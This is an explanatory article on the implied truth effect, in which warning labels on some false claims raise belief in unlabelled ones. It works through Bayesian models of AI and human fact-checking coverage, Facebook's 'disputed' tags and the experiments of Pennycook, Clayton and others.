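# The implied truth effect when AI fact-checks only some viral claims

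## What readers can infer when a claim carries no verdict

The implied truth effect is a side effect of fact-checking in which warnings on some false claims lead readers to believe claims without warnings a little more, or share them more readily, even when those claims are also false. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named it in *The Implied Truth Effect*, after Facebook began tagging disputed news stories following the 2016 US presidential election. They attributed it to the ambiguity of a missing warning, which may mean that nobody has checked the story or that somebody checked it and found nothing wrong. Fact-checkers have always covered only a small selection of the claims in circulation, because making up a claim takes less effort than refuting one. AI systems now issue verdicts too, some at a user's request and some through bots that select claims themselves, but they also check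 only some claims.

A feed might show five viral claims, only one of which, that a city has banned gas stoves, an AI has marked false. The other four look alike because they carry no mark, but each is unmarked for a different reason. The AI has not yet checked a twenty-minute-old photograph of a flood. It checked a report that a senator has resigned and found it true, but the platform shows only warnings. It looked into a claim about a bad batch of vaccine but found conflicting reports and couldn't reach a verdict. The last claim is a prediction that the government will tax savings accounts within two years, and the platform's rules exclude predictions from checking.

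Facebook's early tags left similar gaps. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email according to which the company took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. During that time, the story looked like any other. They add that tags usually go only to blatant fabrications, not to slanted accounts of real events or conspiracy theories that link real events.

Here, a **verdict** is a stated judgement, by a person or an AI, that a claim is true, false or mixed. A platform can show it as a **warning label**, which marks the claim as false, disputed or misleading, or as a **verification label**, which marks it as checked and found true. **Coverage** is the share of claims in circulation that receive a visible verdict. In the feed above, coverage is one in five, although the AI reached a verdict on two claims. The **coverage policy** is the set of rules for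 which claims to check, which verdicts to show and what to show on claims without a visible verdict. In a **hedged answer**, an AI discusses a claim without settling whether it is true. An **abstention** is an AI's refusal or failure to give any verdict on a claim that someone has put to it.

The main purpose of a label is to produce a **warning effect**, which is a fall in belief in, or sharing of, the labelled claim. Any effect on unlabelled claims is **spillover**, which can raise or lower belief or sharing. The implied truth effect is spillover that raises them. **Discernment** is the proportion of true claims that readers believe (or share) minus the proportion of false ones. If readers' belief in true and false unlabelled claims rises by the same amount, their discernment among those claims does not improve.

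### Silence as evidence

People often draw conclusions from the absence of a report. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg wrote in a column for the Illinois Times that a sports fan who worries that the team will trade its star player can reasonably take a lack of news to mean that it has not done so yet. Goldberg also describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades because he thought he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but the news had hardly covered it.

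Goldberg calls a belief of this sort "coverage-supported". Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out the conditions under which Goldberg counts such a belief as knowledge, and they distinguish the missing verdicts in the feed fairly well. There must be a source disposed to report on matters of this kind, and for the savings prediction there is none. The source must reliably uncover and publish what there is to find, which an AI that stalls on conflicting reports does not do. Enough time must have passed, and for the photograph it has not. The source must in fact have been silent. Finally, the reader must be someone whom a report would have reached. This last condition fails if the AI called the claim false in a reply under another copy of the post, which the reader has no way of spotting.

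How much a missing label should change a reader's belief in a claim depends on its **likelihood ratio**, which is how much more often labels are missing from true claims than from false ones. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) gives the rule in its simplest form. The odds that a claim is true after noticing the silence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing. The paper's example is Bertrand Russell's china teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small for any telescope to see. Nobody would have seen the teapot even if it were there, so the lack of sightings isn't evidence either way. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* argues that a gap in the fossil record is very weak evidence against a missing species, because fossils form rarely. A missing warning is weak evidence for the same reason when a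 checker looks at only one claim in a hundred.

### The model with warnings alone

Pennycook and colleagues built a Bayesian model of the inference. The reader in the model starts with beliefs about how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it, and how likely they are to err if they did. They describe the results in words and put the algebra in a supplement, but a version with these three beliefs takes only a few lines.

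Call the prior belief p, the probability of a check c and the checker's error rate e, and suppose that the platform shows warnings only. A true claim gets a warning if the checker takes it up and errs, which has probability ce. It therefore stays blank with probability 1 − ce. A false claim gets a warning if the checker takes it up and is right, so it stays blank with probability 1 − c(1 − e). By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees no label should then believe the claim to this degree:

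p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))]

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true before seeing whether it has a label. The checker picks claims at random, misjudges 5% of those it checks, and labels only the ones it judges false. If it checks a fifth of all claims, 99% of true claims and 81% of false ones get no label. A true claim is then 1.22 times as likely as a false one to be unlabeled, so the reader's belief in an unlabeled claim should rise from 50% to 55%. If the checker covers three quarters of all claims, the ratio is 3.35 and belief should rise to 77%.

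A simple count gives the same numbers. Of 100 claims, a checker with c = 0.2 checks 20 and on average marks 10 of them false. Of the 90 claims left without a verdict, 80 are unchecked and 10 were found true. The reader cannot tell which are which, so the right estimate of the chance that any one of them is true is the weighted average of 50% for the 80 and 95% for the 10, or 55%. At c = 0.75, six in ten claims without a verdict were checked and found true.

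Pennycook and colleagues say the direction of the effect holds whatever the reader's prior and beliefs about checking and errors, but this needs a mild qualification. A missing warning counts in a claim's favour only if true claims draw fewer warnings than false ones, that is, if ce is smaller than c(1 − e), which requires an error rate below one half. If the checker tossed a coin, a missing warning would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and if the checker did worse than that, a missing warning would count against the claim. The reader must also think some checking goes on and must not already be certain about the claim. A related formal model, in *When do Misinformation Policies (not) Work?* (2022), assumes that the regulator's research goes wrong with a probability above zero and below one half. Professional fact-checkers easily keep their error rate below one half, but someone should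 measure whether an AI does so on a breaking story in a language it handles badly.

Within these limits, the reader cannot avoid the effect. A consistent reader's belief before looking at a claim must equal the average of the beliefs the reader might hold after looking. In the example with c = 0.2, one claim in ten carries a warning, and belief in it drops to 0.05. Belief in the other nine must therefore rise to 0.55 to keep the average at 0.50. A 2019 working paper by Pennycook and colleagues accordingly called implied truth "the necessary consequence of Bayesian belief updating", while the published abstract says only that such updating "can lead to" it. The stronger wording is correct for the reader in the model, but the weaker wording is safer for real people. They may never have noticed that the platform labels anything, or they may take a warning as a sign that the whole feed is unreliable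 and lower p itself. The model excludes this second reaction because it holds p fixed.

### Adding verification labels

Suppose the platform now shows both kinds of label. The senator's resignation is marked "true", and claims that passed a check are no longer left blank. True and false claims both stay blank with probability 1 − c, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief in a blank claim returns to p, whatever the error rate. Pennycook and colleagues derive this remedy from their model. David Rand, one of the four, told MIT News in *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* that a reader who sees a story without a label knows "it simply hasn't been checked". Rand also called the original inference "actually perfectly rational", and this is true in the model.

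A missing verdict is neutral evidence about a claim only if the checker picks claims without regard to whether they are true. Overlooking how the checker picks is like the common mistake in the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. A contestant who then switches wins two times in three, because the host never opens the door with the car, but most people think the odds are even. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* traces the error to conditioning on what one has learned while ignoring the protocol that produced it. That shortcut works under a condition called "coarsening at random", which here means that a missing verdict must be equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The paper shows that this condition holds rather infrequently.

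A fact-checker has every reason to violate it. Its business is with falsehood, and if it has any nose for the work it takes up more false claims than true ones. The model of Pennycook and colleagues, as their article sums it up, has one checking probability for all headlines, so the next step goes beyond it. Let the checker take up a share t of true claims and a share f of false ones. With both kinds of label on show, belief in a blank claim should be

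p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If the checker takes up 40% of false claims and 10% of true ones, the probability that a claim without a verdict is true is 0.60. With warnings alone it would be 0.62, so the verification labels lower it only slightly and do not bring it back to 0.50. Nearly all of the implied truth here comes from the checker's choice of claims.

| Labels on show | True claims the AI checks | False claims the AI checks | Justified belief in a blank claim |
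|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 |
| Warnings only | 20% | 20% | 0.55 |
| Warnings only | 75% | 75% | 0.77 |
| Warnings and verifications | any share below 100% | the same share | 0.50 |
| Warnings only | 10% | 40% | 0.62 |
| Warnings and verifications | 10% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Warnings and verifications | 40% | 10% | 0.40 |

*All rows take p = 0.5 and, where it matters, e = 0.05.*

The last row is the reverse case. If an AI mostly confirms well-documented news and seldom checks obscure rumours, the claims it leaves without a verdict tend to be false, and a reader who treated a missing verdict as neutral would be too trusting.

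The formula also covers the vaccine claim. If t and f are the shares of true and false claims on which the AI reaches a verdict, then delays, exclusions and failed searches all lower t, f or both. Suppose the AI checks half of true claims and half of false ones, but fails to settle 40% of the false claims it checks and only 10% of the true ones, because searches on fabricated claims often find nothing. It then reaches a verdict on 45% of all true claims and 30% of all false ones, and belief in a blank claim should fall to 0.44. A platform that printed "no result" on the unsettled claims would give readers better evidence than one that left them blank. Experiments with ChatGPT as fact-checker can test how an "unsure" answer affects people's beliefs.

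### What readers infer and what the record justifies

These figures all assume a reader who knows the checker's habits. Real readers guess at them, so what they infer from a missing verdict is a separate question from what the checker's record (its choice of claims, its delays, its errors) would justify.

Whether labels do harm depends on how accurately readers estimate the checker's coverage and error rate. A reader who estimates both correctly will, on average, believe false claims less once labels arrive, even with the implied truth effect. With p = 0.5, e = 0.05 and a fifth of claims checked, average belief in a false claim falls from 0.50 to about 0.46, because the drop in belief for the few claims with warnings outweighs the small rise for the rest. If a reader of the same feed believes that the AI checks three quarters of all claims, they give each unlabelled claim a 0.77 probability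 of being true, and average belief in false claims rises to 0.63. Labels increase average belief in false claims once the reader's estimate of coverage exceeds 38%, a little under double the true figure. Pennycook and colleagues raise the danger that warnings on a small share of falsehoods could increase belief in false news overall, but Bayesian inference alone cannot produce that result unless readers also overrate the checker.

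It is hard to tell from an experiment whether readers infer too much from a missing verdict. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a study of how AI labels affect judgements of faces, reports in its survey of earlier work that the implied truth effect persists after the labelling policy is explained. This need not be an error, since in the model even a reader who understands the policy believes a claim without a verdict more than before.

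In their second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants that fact-checkers had looked at 75% of the headlines. They also told the group that saw only warnings that unchecked headlines and true ones would both go unlabelled. Afterwards, 38.3% of that group answered that blank headlines had passed a check, compared with 21.5% in the first experiment, which had a fainter warning. For the second experiment's group, "checked and verified" was a better guess than "not checked", because each participant saw 20 blank headlines and, on the stated figures, 12 of them had passed a check. The same guess would be badly wrong on a platform that checks one claim in fifty. The fully correct answer in the experiment, that a blank could be either, came from 6.3% of the group, who had to write it in.

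Other research on silence gives mixed grounds for confidence in readers. Young and colleagues had 325 people read dialogues about a politician who ignored a question on whether a tax reform had worked. Readers took the silence as a sign that the answer was unwelcome to the politician. They drew this conclusion more firmly when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member of the governing party, and when the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than in the street. Their average judgements across the eight versions of the story were very close to a Bayesian model's predictions. People can evidently reason well about why somebody says nothing, at least when they are told the speaker's motives and knowledge, but a claim without a verdict in a feed gives them no such information about the fact-checker.

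*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a lasting error in how people interpret silence in a simpler setting. The main sessions, described in an earlier version of the paper, had 324 subjects. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie; the other had to guess it. The first player earned more from high guesses, so guessers should have taken silence as a sign of a very low number. Instead, they kept guessing too high over 45 rounds. The error persisted even after they had played the other role and, late in the session, seen overall figures on how often players hid each number. Telling them the true number after every round did correct it. A fact-checker has no such motive to hide a result, so the size of the error does not carry over to a feed. Still, the finding is evidence against relying on a published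 coverage rate alone to correct readers' inferences, and readers rarely find out later whether the unlabeled claims in a feed were true.

Different readers may also err in different directions. *When do Misinformation Policies (not) Work?* examines a policy under which people can see that a regulator removes some posts but not which side those posts come from. Readers who take posts at face value learn better under this policy, but those who reason about what else may be missing do worse. People on the right can suppose that right-wing posts are being removed, people on the left can suppose that left-wing posts are, and both keep their existing beliefs. Labels leave more content visible than removal does, but readers still have to guess whose claims the AI checks. A reader who thinks it checks three quarters of one party's claims and a fifth of the other's will give an unlabelled claim a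 0.77 probability of being true if it comes from the first party and 0.55 if it comes from the second. A reader with the opposite suspicion will reverse the two figures.

A source can cover some subjects more thoroughly than others. Bayruns García imagines a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s who hears that the police stop Black drivers without cause and dismisses it because the newspapers would have reported it. The same inference would have been sound for baseball, which the papers covered. But injustice kept reports of such stops from reaching him, and he was unaware of this. An AI checker that is thorough on national politics and nearly absent from local rumour puts its readers in a similar position, because a missing verdict looks the same on both subjects despite the difference in coverage.

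## Facebook's "disputed" tags and the experiments that found the effect

In *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News*, Mosseri (2016), Facebook's vice president for News Feed, announced the company's first warnings on stories in December 2016 and limited them to "the worst of the worst", meaning clear hoaxes that spammers spread for profit. Facebook would use reports from users and other signals to pick out suspect stories, which outside fact-checkers would review. If they found a story fake, Facebook would mark it as disputed and link to an article explaining why. People could still share the story, after a warning, but nobody could promote it as an advertisement, and it might appear lower in the feed. Mosseri announced no mark for stories that passed the check.

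Morris (2017), in *Facebook ‘Disputed News’ Tag Goes Live*, dates the tag's first appearance to 3 March 2017. One of the first stories to carry it came from a website that described itself as satire, though the description was hard to find.

A Facebook spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company moved a story down the feed after one fact-checker rated it false, but added the "disputed" tag only after a second did. A story that only one fact-checker had rated false therefore looked the same as one that nobody had checked.

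Many debunked stories never got the tag. By May 2017 ABC News, one of the partners, had debunked 12 stories under the programme, but users could still share versions of more than half of them without a tag, according to a Guardian investigation quoted by Media Matters. Later that year a source told the Guardian that stories rarely got the tag even after a fact-check. Facebook did not tell its partners how often it used the tag, according to Mother Jones' *Why We're Still in the Dark About Facebook's Fight Against Fake News*.

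The leaked email mentioned earlier contained the first internal figures. Jason White, Facebook's manager of news partnerships, sent it to the fact-checkers in October 2017. He wrote that after a false rating, the company could cut a story's future impressions (the number of times users see it) by 80%. But the process "commonly takes over 3 days", most impressions come in that time, and "we know we miss many". Pennycook and colleagues count the three days from the fact-checkers' verdict. BuzzFeed News, which printed the whole email, counts them from the hoax's publication, and Associated Press' *Fact-checking fake news on Facebook works* (2017) also gives three days as the wait for a false rating. If the three days start at publication, the fact-checkers' own work took up much of the delay, and Facebook acted on verdicts faster than Pennycook and colleagues suggest.

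BuzzFeed News' *These Are 50 Of The Biggest Fake News Hits On Facebook* ranked the most successful fabricated stories of 2017. Facebook's American fact-checking partners had checked 31 of the 50 at least once, according to a passage reprinted by Neatorama (2018). This puts a rough upper limit of 62% on the share that carried a "disputed" tag. The actual share must have been lower, because fact-checked stories often went untagged. Less popular hoaxes probably attracted fewer fact-checkers.

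Facebook dropped the tag in December 2017 and began to show related articles next to disputed stories. Lyons (2017) gave two reasons in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*. Academic research suggested that a strong image such as a red flag might entrench people's beliefs, and the company's own tests had found that people shared a false story less with related articles beside it than with the flag. Lyons did not mention any effect on stories without a flag, although evidence for one was already public. Pennycook and colleagues had posted a first version of their paper that September, under a different title, and Rand had told TheWrap (*Facebook and Fake News*) that flagging was "probably not really effective". Flagging lowered the perceived accuracy of flagged articles by only 3.7% and led readers to assume that articles without a flag were true.

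### Study 1: belief

Pennycook and colleagues ran their first experiment in July and August 2017, while the tags were still in use. They recruited 5,271 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant judged 24 headlines laid out as Facebook posts, with a picture, an opening sentence and a source. Twelve were true stories from mainstream outlets, and the other twelve were complete fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. Half the headlines were favorable to Republicans and half to Democrats.

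The control group saw no tags. In the warning group, six of the twelve false headlines carried Facebook's tag, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", and the other 18 headlines had no tag. The researchers swapped the tagged and untagged false headlines between two versions of the survey, so that differences between the two sets could not come from the stories. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

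Tags lowered belief in tagged headlines by 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.052) and raised belief in untagged ones by 0.011 (0.005 to 0.018). One step on the four-point scale is 0.33, so the warning effect is equivalent to about one rating in ten dropping a step, and the implied truth effect to about one in thirty rising a step. Average belief in false headlines was 0.220 in the control group. In the group shown tags, it was 0.187 for tagged false headlines and 0.229 for untagged ones. Average belief in true headlines was 0.530 in the control group and 0.542 in the group shown tags. The increase for untagged headlines did not differ significantly between true and false ones, so readers trusted untagged news slightly more in general but were no better at telling which of it was true.

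The results also count against Facebook's fear that warnings would entrench false beliefs. Tags reduced belief more for headlines that favored the participant's own side, which is where entrenchment should have made them backfire. The regression implies a fall in belief of about 0.043 for these headlines and 0.022 for uncongenial ones. The averages printed in the article show belief in uncongenial headlines rising from 0.164 to 0.187 with a tag, but the two numbers appear to have been swapped, and reversing them gives a fall that agrees with the regression. Facebook's other reason, that related articles reduced sharing more than the flag did, may have been sound, but Lyons gave no figures for it.

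The published analysis found no significant difference between Trump and Clinton supporters in the size of the implied truth effect (p = 0.49). Earlier, WSHU (2017), an American public radio station, had reported that the effect was strongest among Trump supporters and young people. Rand's explanation was that readers who think the fact-checkers are biased may reason that if "even these biased fact checkers" let an outlandish story pass, it must be true. That inference is sensible for someone who believes that hostile fact-checkers examine every story from the reader's side, but the difference between Trump and Clinton supporters that it would explain may not exist.

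The researchers had registered in advance a set of simple comparisons of each participant's average ratings, but then learned that this method can give biased results because it ignores variation between headlines. For the published analysis, they switched to a single regression on all 126,214 ratings that allows for variation among participants and among headlines. The planned analysis gives much the same results, and the researchers registered the new method in advance for their second experiment. Both facts ease the suspicion that a change of method after data collection usually raises, especially when the effect is this small.

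They also asked some participants in the warning group how they had interpreted the untagged headlines. About half said the headlines had not been checked, 21.5% said they had been checked and verified, and 28.3% gave some other answer. Comments on the tag suggested that many participants had either not noticed it or not understood it, which would help explain why both effects were so small.

### Study 2: sharing

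The second experiment, in February 2019, used a hard-to-miss warning, the word FALSE stamped in red across the picture. Instead of judging each headline's accuracy, participants said whether they would consider sharing it if they saw it on Facebook. Of 2,991 recruits, the researchers turned away 1,406 who had no social media account or would never share political content, and dropped 17 who gave no answers, leaving 1,568.

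Each participant saw 16 false and 16 true headlines from a pool of 64. The control group saw no stamps. A second group saw FALSE on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group saw FALSE on 12 of the false headlines and TRUE on 12 of the true ones. The instructions gave the 75% figure for checking mentioned earlier and explained to each group what a stamp or its absence meant.

| Headline | No stamps | FALSE stamps only | FALSE and TRUE stamps |
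|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped FALSE | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped TRUE | – | – | 46.0% |

*Share of headlines that participants would consider sharing, from Pennycook and colleagues. The article also prints the 40.9% once as 40.1%.*

FALSE stamps nearly halved the sharing of the headlines that carried them, from 29.8% to 16.1%. As in Study 1, the stamps worked best on false headlines that suited the participant's politics, reducing sharing by 17 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others. But false headlines without a stamp were shared more than when no headlines were labelled, rising from 29.8% to 36.2%. Sharing of unlabelled true headlines rose less, from 40.9% to 44.5%. Discernment, the gap between the sharing of true and false headlines, therefore fell from 11.1 points to 8.3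 among unlabelled headlines. The evidence that false headlines gained more than true ones is fairly weak (p = 0.038), and Study 1 found no such difference for belief.

Adding TRUE stamps removed the implied truth effect, as the Bayesian model in the previous section predicts. But it also pushed sharing of unlabelled headlines below the control group's level, to 26.9% for false headlines and 35.2% for true ones. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people consider more than accuracy when they share, such as the risk to their reputation. Someone might think a headline is as likely to be true as before and still hesitate to share it when other headlines on the same page have a TRUE stamp. The remedy therefore has a drawback, since participants also held back true stories that nobody had verified. Later work tends to cite the benefit without mentioning this drawback. For example, *Assessing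 How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026) credits the "verified" label with countering the problem.

TRUE stamps also cut the share of participants who said afterwards that unlabelled headlines had been checked and verified, from the 38.3% reported earlier to 16.0%. This drop is the best direct evidence that readers draw conclusions about checking from a missing label. The third group's instructions ruled out the "verified" answer, so the 16% who gave it had probably misread or forgotten them. The second group must have had some careless readers too. If it had as many, the ambiguity of the missing label accounts for about 22 of the 38.3 percentage points.

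A simpler explanation, contrast between headlines, would also fit the sharing figures taken alone. An unlabelled headline may look respectable next to a red FALSE and doubtful next to a TRUE, even if the reader never thinks about fact-checkers. Contrast would also explain why sharing fell below the control level in the third group. Participants' answers about checking suggest that contrast isn't the whole explanation, but the researchers collected those answers after the sharing decisions, so some participants may have worked out what a missing label meant only when asked.

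Pennycook and colleagues also report that when some headlines were stamped FALSE, having no label raised a headline's odds of being shared by 26%, about as much as the 23% increase from an explicit TRUE stamp. These figures can't be compared directly to judge how badly people misread a missing label, because the 26% averages over true and false headlines, while only true ones could carry a TRUE stamp. Among true headlines alone, a missing label raised sharing by 3.6 points and a TRUE stamp by 5.1.

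### From a survey to a feed

Mechanical Turk workers do not represent the American public. Pennycook and colleagues reply that a representative sample would not obviously be better, because the people who matter are those who read and share fake news online. This argument fits Study 2, which screened for people willing to share political content, better than Study 1, which did not. Both studies also showed participants only political headlines, half of them false, and asked for a judgement on each. People scrolling through a feed see such headlines among family photographs and may not stop to judge them. The studies also could not show whether a label changes how often people click through to the full article, or what they believe after reading it.

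The sharing in Study 2 was hypothetical. The researchers defend the measure by citing their earlier work, which found that the political headlines Mechanical Turk workers said they would share were also the ones Twitter users shared most. This is good evidence that survey answers track which headlines spread, but it does not show whether a label that changes stated intentions by six points would change real sharing by as much. Study 1 also asked about sharing, right after asking about accuracy, and found the same pattern, but the effects were extremely small and not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that thinking about accuracy first distorted the answers.

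The much larger effects in Study 2 could have several causes. The researchers expected the bolder stamp to strengthen them, but they had also added instructions about fact-checking, changed the question, screened the participants and used different headlines. Study 1 is a better starting point for predicting the effect of a faint label on a real platform. An effect of 0.011 is easy to miss in a smaller sample, which may be why later experiments did not find it.

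Facebook could have answered many of these questions from its own records. Pennycook and colleagues complain that the company released little data and made it extremely difficult for academics to run studies on the site.

### Break-even coverage

Whether warnings raise or lower belief in false claims overall depends on how many of those claims carry one. Let w be the size of the warning effect, t the size of the implied truth effect on false claims, and c the share of false claims with a warning. The average change in belief across all false claims is then

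(1 − c)t − cw

Warnings reduce belief in false claims overall if this is negative, which happens when c is greater than

t / (w + t)

The same formula gives the break-even coverage for sharing, which is the share of false headlines that must be stamped for the two effects to cancel out. In Study 2, the stamps lowered sharing of stamped false headlines from 29.8% to 16.1% (w = 13.7 points) and raised sharing of unstamped ones from 29.8% to 36.2% (t = 6.4 points), so the break-even coverage is 6.4 / 20.1, or 32%. The experiment stamped 75% of the false headlines, well above that, and average sharing of false headlines fell from 29.8% to 21.1%. If the researchers had stamped only 10% of them and both effects had stayed the same size, average sharing would have risen to 34.2%.

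| Study and measure | w | t | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, average belief in false headlines | 0.033 | 0.009 | 21% |
| Study 1, regression | 0.032 | 0.011 | 26% |
| Study 2, regression (log odds of sharing) | 0.813 | 0.230 | 22% |
| Study 2, sharing of false headlines (points) | 13.7 | 6.4 | 32% |

*Calculated from the results of Pennycook and colleagues. In the regression rows, t averages over true and false headlines.*

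Pennycook and colleagues give a higher threshold, writing that warnings will increase the average perceived accuracy and spread of fake news if fewer than one-third of false headlines are tagged. This number seems to come from their finding that the implied truth effect is roughly one-third as large as the warning effect. But if t is a third of w, the break-even coverage is one-quarter, because each tagged claim offsets three untagged ones. One-third is close to the highest figure in the table, so it is a slightly pessimistic estimate for warnings. All these figures are imprecise, however. Pairing the extreme ends of the two confidence intervals in Study 1 gives a break-even coverage anywhere from 8% to 58%. That range exaggerates the uncertainty, but differences of a few points still don't mean much.

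For a platform, c should be the share of *views* of false claims that come with a warning, since a tag does nothing for people who saw the story before it was tagged. Suppose, generously, that Facebook tagged all 31 of the top 50 hoaxes that its partners had checked, that the hoaxes were equally popular, and that each got three quarters of its views before the tag appeared. Only about 16% of the views would then have come with a warning, less than any break-even figure in the table. Demoting tagged stories would have reduced the percentage further, but only by reducing views of known hoaxes, a benefit the formula omits.

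Whether tags at that level did more harm than good depends on whether t stays the same when coverage is low, and there is good reason to think it shrinks. Participants in these experiments had reason to expect a lot of checking. The instructions in Study 2 gave the figure of 75%, and a quarter of the headlines in Study 1's warning group carried a tag. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge in a parenthesis that the effect may be smaller if people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

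The Bayesian model shows how far t could fall. Take a checker that never errs and a reader who starts with belief p in every claim and knows c exactly. A warning reduces this reader's belief to zero, so w = p. A missing warning raises it to p / (1 − (1 − p)c), and t is the difference between that and p. Putting both into the formula gives a break-even coverage of

(1 − p)c

This is always less than c. With p at 0.5, the break-even coverage is 37.5% if the checker covers 75% of false claims, and 1% if it covers 2%. Because t shrinks with coverage, even very sparse warnings do this reader no net harm, which is consistent with the previous section.

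The opposite case is a reader who knows that a platform labels falsehoods but doesn't know how many it misses, and who trusts unlabelled claims as much at 2% coverage as at 75%. For this reader, the figures in the table apply directly, and Facebook's tags would probably have made matters worse. Real readers presumably fall somewhere in between. Neither experiment shows where, because neither compared groups that saw different levels of coverage, and both labelled a far larger share of false headlines than Facebook probably did.

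## Later experiments: no spillover, general doubt and unlabelled images

Results from other experiments seem to conflict on how labels affect belief in nearby unlabelled claims. In some experiments, belief did not measurably change. In others it fell, even for true claims, and in one experiment with pictures it rose. Much of the conflict comes from small samples and differences in what the researchers told participants.

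### Tags with no measurable spillover

Clayton, Blair and colleagues, in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, recruited 2,994 Americans on Mechanical Turk in May 2017, two months before Pennycook and colleagues began their first study. They had preregistered the question of spillover without having seen that team's work. Most participants saw nine political headlines formatted as Facebook posts: three true ones, three false ones that favoured Donald Trump and three false ones that attacked him. In the groups with tags, four of the six false headlines were labelled "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". Some participants also first read a general warning modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. Everyone rated the headlines' accuracy from 1 to 4.

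The tags reduced belief more than they did for Pennycook and colleagues. "Disputed" lowered belief in the headlines that carried it by 0.24 points, and "Rated false" lowered it by 0.34. Without any tag or warning, 29% of participants thought a false headline was somewhat or very accurate, compared with 19% when it was tagged "Disputed" and 16% when it was tagged "Rated false". Clayton and colleagues suspect that the difference between the studies comes partly from their own questionnaire, which asked people to judge political statements before they saw the headlines and may have made them warier.

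Belief in untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points in the "Disputed" group and 0.04 in the "Rated false" group. Belief in true headlines rose by 0.06 and 0.03, respectively. None of the four changes was statistically significant. The abstract says that the tags did not affect unlabelled headlines, but the main text says that the study lacked the precision to detect an effect as small as the one Pennycook and colleagues had found.

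That effect was 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.03 on this one. The 95% confidence interval for untagged false headlines in the "Disputed" group runs from −0.07 to 0.11. A real effect of 0.03 would reach statistical significance only about one time in nine, and the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were four times that size. The estimate is this imprecise because each participant who saw tags rated only two untagged false headlines, and the researchers excluded any that appeared before the first tag. In Pennycook and colleagues' first study, each participant in the warning group rated 18 untagged headlines. A precision-weighted average of the two studies' "Disputed" estimates would give Clayton and colleagues' figure less than 5% of the weight and leave the result at 0.011 on the 0-to-1 scale.

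The share of false headlines that were tagged cannot explain the difference either. Clayton and colleagues tagged two thirds of them, compared with half in Pennycook and colleagues' first study and three quarters in their second. If participants judge a checker's coverage by what they see, the implied truth effect on belief should have been larger in Clayton and colleagues' study than in Pennycook and colleagues' first.

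The two results therefore don't conflict. Clayton and colleagues' data are consistent with an effect of the size that Pennycook and colleagues found, and also with no effect. They do make a large effect on belief unlikely. By the formula in the previous section, the break-even coverage is 8% for "Disputed" and 11% for "Rated false", and even at the upper ends of the intervals for spillover it is only 31% and 32%. The experiment is less informative about sharing, where Pennycook and colleagues found their largest effects, because its tags did not measurably reduce people's willingness to share even the tagged headlines.

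### Doubt that spreads to true claims

The general warning did cause measurable spillover in the opposite direction, lowering belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true ones by 0.12. Clayton and colleagues compare this to the "tainted truth" effect in research on eyewitnesses, in which people warned about misinformation overcorrect and recognise fewer of the things they saw. If losing a point of belief in a true headline does as much harm as losing a point in a false one does good, such a warning is beneficial overall only in a feed where over 60% of the headlines are false.

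The warning lowered belief in true headlines only among people who saw no tags. Among those who had read the warning, belief in true headlines was 0.15 points higher if some false headlines were tagged "Disputed" and 0.17 higher if some were tagged "Rated false". Clayton and colleagues describe the effects of tags mainly for people who had not read the warning, for whom the figures were 0.06 and 0.03. The difference between warned and unwarned people is significant only for "Rated false", and it depends on one unusually distrustful group of about 420 people. Still, it suggests that specific tags can limit general suspicion, perhaps because people who know that false stories are present assume the untagged ones are more likely to be true.

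*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), a study of warning banners on search pages, describes a similar result from another team. Participants read one of four general warnings, or none, and then read four factual headlines about climate change. Those warned that misinformation is everywhere found the headlines less credible than all the other groups did.

A larger set of experiments suggests that fact-checks can have this drawback too. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, surveyed 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Participants in the treatment groups each saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, which were either fact-checks, tips on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. Each type came in two versions. One version of the fact-checks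 stressed who had made the false claim, and the other stressed the claim itself. Participants then rated three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

In the United States, the fact-checks that stressed the speaker lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. Those that stressed the claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.37 and had no significant effect on belief in true ones. In Poland, the fact-checks that stressed the claim lowered belief in true statements by 0.16, while those that stressed the speaker had no significant effect on it. The two versions did not differ significantly in either country, and more than a third of participants failed a question about what they had seen, so the difference in pattern between the countries may be noise. In Hong Kong, no intervention had a significant effect.

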